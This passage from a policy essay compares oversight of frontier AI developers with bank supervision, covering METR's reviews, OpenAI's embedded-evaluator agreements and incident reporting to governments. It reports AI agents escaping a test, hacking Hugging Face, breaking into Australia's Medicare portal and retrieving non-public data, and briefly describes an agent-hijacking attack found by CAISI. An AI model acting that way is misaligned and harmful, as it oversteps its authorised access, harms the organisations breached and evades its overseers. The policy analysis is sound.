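The public learned METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

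Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models safely, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and a company worried about the speed of AI progress has grounds for withholding details that could increase it. But the redactions would also suit a company that wanted to avoid awkward questions, and a reader cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

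METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what the evidence meant. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it.

Confidential evidence mattered even more in METR's review of another part of the August report, which covered whether Anthropic's models might work against their users or the company in high-stakes settings. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. METR thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards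 or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that access changes what an evaluator concludes, and that it can make the conclusion less favorable to the company. How serious the weakness is remains much harder to judge, because METR can't describe the examples.

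An evaluator that holds confidential information also has to protect it. METR reported in August that it had two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident. The incidents give some support to Anthropic's caution and its decision to have the team work on company equipment.

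### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are independent groups that study dangerous or unwanted behaviour in AI models. The fourth, Goodfire, develops tools to analyse what happens inside a model.

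| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Six people will spend four months on this. | Two reports, with limits on the use of what employees say. |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement. | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms. |
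| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and debug them. | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Under terms Apollo Research negotiated, OpenAI may remove the evidence behind a conclusion if that evidence is confidential, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also stressed its right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings.

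Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually candid account of the limits on the group's access. Its staff will see models' unedited written reasoning, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI has not released. But Transluce says this is "not comparable" to the access an employee has, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly.

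The ban on publishing results about in-house models is a serious restriction if Bennett is right that the worst risks will arise from in-house use. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee could act on a worrying result, but if it did nothing, Transluce could not publish the result to put pressure on it.

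Delays in publication matter more here than they would in banking. A bank's supervisor can act on a problem the day they learn of it, even if the public never hears about it. If an assessor can put pressure on a company only by publishing, a delay of a few months postpones that pressure too.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described them as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the agreements because the partners were credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, which seems fair since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

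Apollo Research had also asked for more access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's, because tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the summer's incident with OpenAI's agents. Seven weeks later, Apollo Research accepted access with defined limits. The pilot does let it examine models during training and internal use, which addresses the paper's objection to relying on tests of finished models.

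### What employees can say

Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from press coverage of employees' careless remarks. Apollo Research can still follow up a remark by looking for records, so the restriction does little harm unless its access to records is narrow.

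The rule does not help an employee who is nervous about talking. On 9 October, about five weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety.

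Korbak linked the dismissal to METR, saying that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The published accounts don't show which side is right. Both could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. An engineer who has noticed something odd gains very little personally by mentioning it to an outsider, and after October may think they could be fired for it.

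The hypothetical calculation of when a firm reports assumed that any harm from reporting would fall on the firm. Here it falls on one person, who may stay silent even if the company as a whole would prefer them to speak. A bank would find it harder to make people afraid to speak, because Principle 11 requires it to be open with its regulators. If it dismissed someone for what they had told the FCA, it could expect the FCA to ask why. METR could only write about such a case, within the terms of its agreement.

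OpenAI could easily reduce the problem by telling its staff in writing what they may discuss with assessors and promising that no one will suffer for answering them honestly.

### How the evaluators differ from bank supervisors

The table compares the PRA's supervision of a large bank with METR's access at Anthropic, the fullest of this kind, and with one of the more limited agreements at OpenAI.

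| | PRA at a large bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Acts of Parliament and the PRA's rules | Anthropic's voluntary commitment | A six-week agreement |
| Power to compel | Can demand documents, interviews and outside reviews | None | None, but it can report what OpenAI refused |
| Power to sanction | Fines, extra capital and limits on the bank's business | Published criticism | Published criticism |
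| Who may end it | The bank can't, unless it gives up its regulated business | Anthropic or METR | It ends by itself, though both sides intend a second phase in 2027 |
| Who learns the findings | The PRA and the bank, with few exceptions | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full |

Banking supervision can be secret because the supervisor has the power to act on what it knows. METR has no such power, so its influence depends on what it can tell other people. Any redaction of the evidence by Anthropic weakens METR's only sanction, so it does more damage than confidentiality does at a bank, even if the reasons for it are just as good.

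METR's lack of power over releases may have helped it get information. Anthropic gave METR more information than METR expected, and might have been more guarded with an official who could use the same data to delay a model worth billions of dollars. A law that let evaluators stop a release would also need to let them demand information, because the company would have much less reason to volunteer it.

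Even so, the power to act matters a lot. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had it, although they used it too slowly. METR has told Anthropic and the public that the company's monitoring is weaker than it looked, but if Anthropic left the monitoring unchanged, METR could only repeat the warning.

These arrangements don't create an open-ended duty to disclose either. METR learns what it asks about, what Anthropic chooses to show it and what its staff happen to notice. If Anthropic found something alarming that METR had no reason to suspect, it would be committed only to giving METR access, and METR might come across the problem in an internal document or conversation. That is better than an annual questionnaire, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to tell METR about the problem. Such an obligation would be easier to meet here than in most industries, because Anthropic has already learned from METR's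 past reviews much of what METR wants to know.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

The writer SE Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after Amodei's first essay, objects that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away.

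Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have replied to Gyges directly, but both have taken positions on these points. METR disclosed the ties itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

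These answers address the influence of money better than the influence of friendship. A supervisor can come to share a bank's outlook without taking money from it, and METR's staff share friends, offices and many assumptions with the people they assess. Their published work is somewhat reassuring, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to contradict Anthropic on its early warning threshold or to say publicly that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. But nobody can see any criticisms that an evaluator considered and dropped.

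The objection about staff was strong in September, when the equivalent of two and a half people were studying Anthropic's research speed. The team of six is an improvement, but it is still less than half the size of the team that supervised Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. METR has money to grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic is also bringing in other evaluators. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be less independent than METR.

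Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable", which is a more modest claim than the comparison with bank supervisors suggests. It doesn't claim that METR can overrule it. Expelling METR after such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. That protection would be weakest if METR found something so damaging that expelling it would be less embarrassing than letting it publish. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would largely solve this problem, as long as the law also stopped companies from choosing a more agreeable evaluator.

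Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises a problem that a law could not solve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she doubts that words such as "verifying" and "auditing" yet describe what evaluators do. An auditor checks a company's accounts against agreed standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect, so the redactions at Anthropic harm the whole field. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

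## Governments and frontier AI developers: who is told, and by what route

Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have access but lack the legal power that governments can have. Governments, though, often learn about events inside an AI company only if the company decides to tell them. In 2026, OpenAI emailed a public inbox to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a health data portal almost three months earlier. By contrast, when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, they told the US government before announcing the findings that December.

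### An email to a public inbox

The agent in the Australian case was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June, US time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

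OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It was reviewing old training and test runs because, in July, other OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for reporting security flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), staff checked that inbox once a day. They read the email on 11 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing.

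About 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done. Better monitoring could have shortened that period, but a reporting duty could not. For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The FCA made much the same point about JPMorgan, which could have met its duty in March 2012 with a general indication of concern.

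Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to report such an incident, so OpenAI applied its own criterion. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the agents also breached the websites of a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department. OpenAI decided that the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare didn't meet its criterion, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

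A supervisor might have helped with that last decision. Whether a failed attempt is worth reporting depends on what the official is worried about, and an official studying how agents respond to obstacles would have wanted to hear that this agent had moved on to an easier target. With the Medicare breach, though, OpenAI didn't need a supervisor to tell it that a government would want to know an AI agent had broken into its health system.

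The penalty for silence was also close to zero, as was the chance that Australia would find out by itself. The invented calculation of when a firm reports would therefore predict that OpenAI said nothing. It did report, though late, so it must have had other reasons, perhaps concern for its reputation after the Hugging Face incident or a belief that it should report.

### Contact with the wrong officials

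OpenAI already had contacts in the Australian government. Before it announced an Australian office, it emailed an industry department official a confidential briefing and asked whether the minister would like to comment, according to documents the department released (DISR, 2026). In December 2025 it launched a national programme to support AI infrastructure and train workers (OpenAI, 2025). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

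These contacts existed to promote investment. An official who arranges a minister's quote for a press release may be friendly and easy to reach, but isn't an obvious person to tell about a dangerous model. A government could therefore have a long relationship with a developer that doesn't help with disclosure.

The email also went to people who were badly placed to recognise its importance. It described a "security vulnerability", and cybersecurity staff treated it as one, checking that the flaw was real and fixing it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that procedures designed for malicious attacks didn't suit an incident of this kind. Because officials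 weren't sure how novel the incident was, they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

The warnings about London Capital & Finance also failed to reach the right people, and the remedy here could be similarly cheap. A published telephone number for AI incidents, with specialists on call, would have got OpenAI's report to someone who understood it, without the government having to assign officials to OpenAI.

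The review called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended exploring secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, and considering mandatory reporting with deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour. These measures would give Australia both a working relationship with AI companies and a duty on them to report. In November the government announced plans for a regulator and compulsory reporting, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government wants "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

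OpenAI seems unlikely to oppose a duty to report in principle. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It will be harder to agree on which incidents must be reported.

The review recommends that the government keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in Australia. This may give the government more leverage over them, as the review argues, but it could also weaken the other recommendations, because a government that wants a company's investment has a reason to be lenient with it. The PRA has a milder version of this problem, since it has to support the UK's competitiveness as well as the soundness of banks.

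### Telling Washington first

On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

US officials had already acted on the news. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move to newer standards faster. Officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

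The laws that require AI companies to report incidents don't clearly cover a discovery that hasn't harmed anyone. The companies instead followed the custom among security researchers of warning the people who can fix a flaw before publishing anything about it. Both companies also had suitable contacts through testing agreements, in place since August 2024, with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US cryptographic standards.

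The fact that Washington heard before Canberra is weak evidence that better relationships make companies more candid, because the cases differ in other ways. The cryptographic discovery made the companies look capable, whereas the Medicare breach was embarrassing. OpenAI had also apologised to Australia about two months before the joint statement and promised to do better. The comparison is somewhat better evidence that a report is more useful when it reaches people who can judge it, since the NSA changed its advice before the public knew there was anything to worry about.

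Telling the government about their findings may have led to OpenAI and Anthropic being asked to pause their research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency also asked them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The NSA's request may have been sensible, but a company that expects an official to ask it to stop its research has a stronger reason to delay telling the government next time.

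### What developers must report

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report that an agent has escaped and hacked someone, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. Several other laws have narrower triggers:

- California's SB 53 covers critical safety incidents, which are mainly catastrophic harm, injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases where a model deceives its developer.
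- New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, using essentially the same definition.
- Illinois's SB 315 will start at the same time, with the same deadline and much the same definition.
- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the American definition. The European definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack, because nobody died and it didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. Guidance from the European Commission treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office anyway.

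These laws might let a developer tell nobody when its AI breaks into another organisation's computers. In an invented case set in February 2027, an agent that Hazel AI of California is still training breaks into a Belgian hospital's appointment system, copies a list of files and leaves. Hazel probably doesn't have to report this to California or New York, because nobody was hurt. Its lawyers could argue that the break-in wasn't a serious incident under European law, and that the Act doesn't cover a model still in training.

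A duty worded like Principle 11 would cover the break-in, because any regulator responsible for AI safety would reasonably expect to hear about it. Hazel could work that out without having met an official. An open-ended duty could therefore be of some use before a government had hired any supervisors, at least for incidents as clearly reportable as the worst ones of 2026. It would be much less clear whether Hazel had to report an agent that looked for a way into the hospital and gave up.

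### What five public bodies can do

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require officials to follow one company or meet it on a schedule. The table compares the bodies that receive reports or test models.

| Body | What it can demand by law | Regular contact with developers | What can follow silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Documents, answers to questions and access to models for evaluation | Reports on new models from companies that have signed its code of practice | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on selling the model |
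| New York's AI office | Incident reports and other filings, from 2027 | None until the law takes effect | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk from in-house use | A summary roughly every three months | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation |
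| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Joint testing and research, by agreement | No penalty |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Testing before and after release, by agreement | No penalty of its own, though its parent department controls exports |

The bodies with the strongest claims to information mostly aren't the ones with the closest technical contact. In banking, the PRA's supervisors have both.

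### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its powers to demand information and evaluate models came into force on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. If ten developers needed its attention, it would have fewer than four people for each, compared with the 15 assigned to Silicon Valley Bank alone.

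Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most powerful models by the time it releases them. It also commits to an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Officials therefore receive regular information even when nothing has gone wrong. But every signatory follows the same code, so the AI Office can't use it to raise a concern about one company, as the PRA can in a letter.

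The AI Office began questioning companies itself in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about the summer's incidents, in which Anthropic's models had also gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

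A company can learn from such a request what interests the regulator, just as a bank could from more frequent questions about deposits. After answering it, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that the AI Office wants to hear about the next escape. Under an open-ended duty like Principle 11, that knowledge would oblige OpenAI to report the escape. But the AI Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, so OpenAI could know that the AI Office wants to hear about an escape and still have no duty to report it.

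The AI Office can ask again, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. But as in Wills's scheme, officials will mostly ask about problems they already suspect.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers this kind of incident, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar doubts among legal experts. The Commission has a reasonable reply: developers must assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and a developer that can't contain its agents during tests may be failing to do that. But if the Commission loses the argument, its powers will be weakest over in-house development, where Bennett expects the most serious risks.

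The Commission has moved slowly by the standards of AI development. On 6 December, 126 days after its powers began, it was still "assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released new models since the summer, so answers about how they contained the old ones are already less useful, though some delay is understandable when officials are using a law for the first time and expect companies to contest it. An official who regularly spoke to the companies' security teams could have asked most of these questions in July.

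### New York and California

New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the AI office would assess large frontier developers and publish a report each year. Developers' reporting duties don't start until 2027, so there is no record yet of how the AI office uses them.

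The choice of department is promising because its examiners are used to reading companies' confidential papers and writing to them about problems, and it has experience charging firms for the cost of overseeing them. Most governments would have to develop these practices from scratch. However, the department's existing powers over banks don't extend to AI companies, and the RAISE Act doesn't let the office approve or delay a model. Experience also doesn't guarantee success, since the department supervised Signature Bank, one of the three large banks that failed in 2023.

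The office would also need people who understand AI. An examiner who knows how to question a bank's treasurer may not know which answers from a head of research should cause alarm, just as the inspectors at Davis-Besse didn't know what the rust meant. Any AI supervisor faces this staffing problem, but it could be worse for a state office, which would compete for recruits with national governments as well as with the companies.

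California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, is less like a bank supervisor. Under SB 53 it receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but the law doesn't set up a team to examine the developers that send them.

SB 53 leaves the developer to decide which authority should receive its 24-hour report of an imminent danger. A company whose AI agent is out of control in a hospital's computers might reasonably report to the police, the FBI, a federal cybersecurity agency or the state. OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows how much delay a poor choice can cause. A single official contact would remove the need to choose.

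The most useful part of the Californian law may be its requirement that large developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. This gives the state information about models before the public sees them, a stage at which European law is uncertain. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and can propose a different schedule from the usual three months. JPMorgan's supervisors also received regular figures that the bank had selected.

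From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. If the summaries are detailed enough, developers could learn what others considered reportable, much as small financial firms learn from the FCA's examples. But the definition is so narrow that there may be very few reports to summarise.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI know the technology better than most regulators. The British institute is part of the government's technology department and says it has more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release and studies how to make them safer. Companies take part voluntarily.

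This can work quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) describes how CAISI's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on someone's behalf. They found two new flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked in about half of their attempts, and would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

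CAISI's staff found those flaws themselves, in a product that OpenAI had asked them to examine. A regulator with the power to impose fines could hardly have got a faster result. The episode is good evidence that skilled officials can help a willing company, but we can infer little from it about whether the same company would volunteer bad news that officials hadn't found. Neither institute can compel a company to do so.

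Both institutes depend on companies' consent, as METR does, but unlike a nonprofit, they can draw on classified information and specialists in weapons and computer security, and a company that turned them away would have to explain itself to a government. Their lack of formal power may also make companies more candid, as it may have done with METR, and the institutes could lose some of that candour if a legislature made them regulators.

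### Early access under secret rules

The US government can apply considerable pressure without a reporting law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

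Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems fair, at least for companies that have just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, since they will find it harder to decline an invitation to share their own.

The arrangement lets officials tell a developer what worries them about a particular model. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration wouldn't disclose how the arrangement works. Officials have good reasons to keep some details secret. For example, if a developer knew the details of a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, it could train its model to pass.

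UK bank supervision is secretive too. The PRA keeps its letters to banks confidential, but it publishes its rules, general approach and powers, so a new bank can read these before meeting anyone at the PRA. If the American framework itself is secret, a developer outside the talks can't know what the government expects, and one inside can't check whether officials are treating it the same as its competitors. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials made a decision on careful technical grounds or as a political favour or punishment.

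The framework is also voluntary and tied to releases. If a company uses a model in-house for months before releasing it, officials may see it only in the last 30 days. The Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so pre-release access might not have revealed it. Fischer and Presta report that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord in September that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. How much the accord helps disclosure will depend on whether anyone in government sees the results.

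### Which comes closest to a bank supervisor

In practice, the US government now meets both parts of Wills's definition of supervision. It sees some models before the public does, and it has delayed or limited releases as it saw fit. In that sense it already behaves more like a bank supervisor than any other government does, but developers have no published rule to consult and no settled procedure for challenging a decision. A change of president or mood could end the arrangement or make it much harsher.

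The European AI Office is closer to the PRA in the ways that matter for a disclosure duty. The European Parliament and member states gave it public powers, companies that sell in Europe can't dismiss it, and it can punish them for withholding information it requests. It has begun to question developers about specific incidents. Its main weaknesses are a small staff and uncertain authority over models in development.

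The AI Office could reduce the first of these without new legislation by giving each leading developer a regular contact, even if each contact had to cover two or three companies. That official could reply to every model report with a short letter listing what the office wanted to hear about next. At first the letters would be requests, because the Act contains no open-ended duty. Signatories to the code might well comply, and legislators could use their responses to judge whether a binding duty was worth adding.

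The British institute would be a strong candidate if it had legal powers, because it already has expertise, which is harder to acquire. New York's office may become one if it hires technical staff and follows up on companies' filings by talking to them. California's recipient would have to become a different kind of organisation.

None of this would automatically help a country like Australia, where few frontier models are built but agents can still do damage. It can't expect to keep a dedicated team for every foreign developer. Banking partly solves this problem by having the authorities in a bank's home country oversee the whole group and share information with those abroad. American officials did something similar when they briefed Britain about the cryptographic weaknesses. To learn of an incident like the Medicare breach, an Australian regulator would need either a duty on the developer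 to tell it directly or an agreement that its American counterpart would pass on the news. The agreement would work only if the developer had told US officials.
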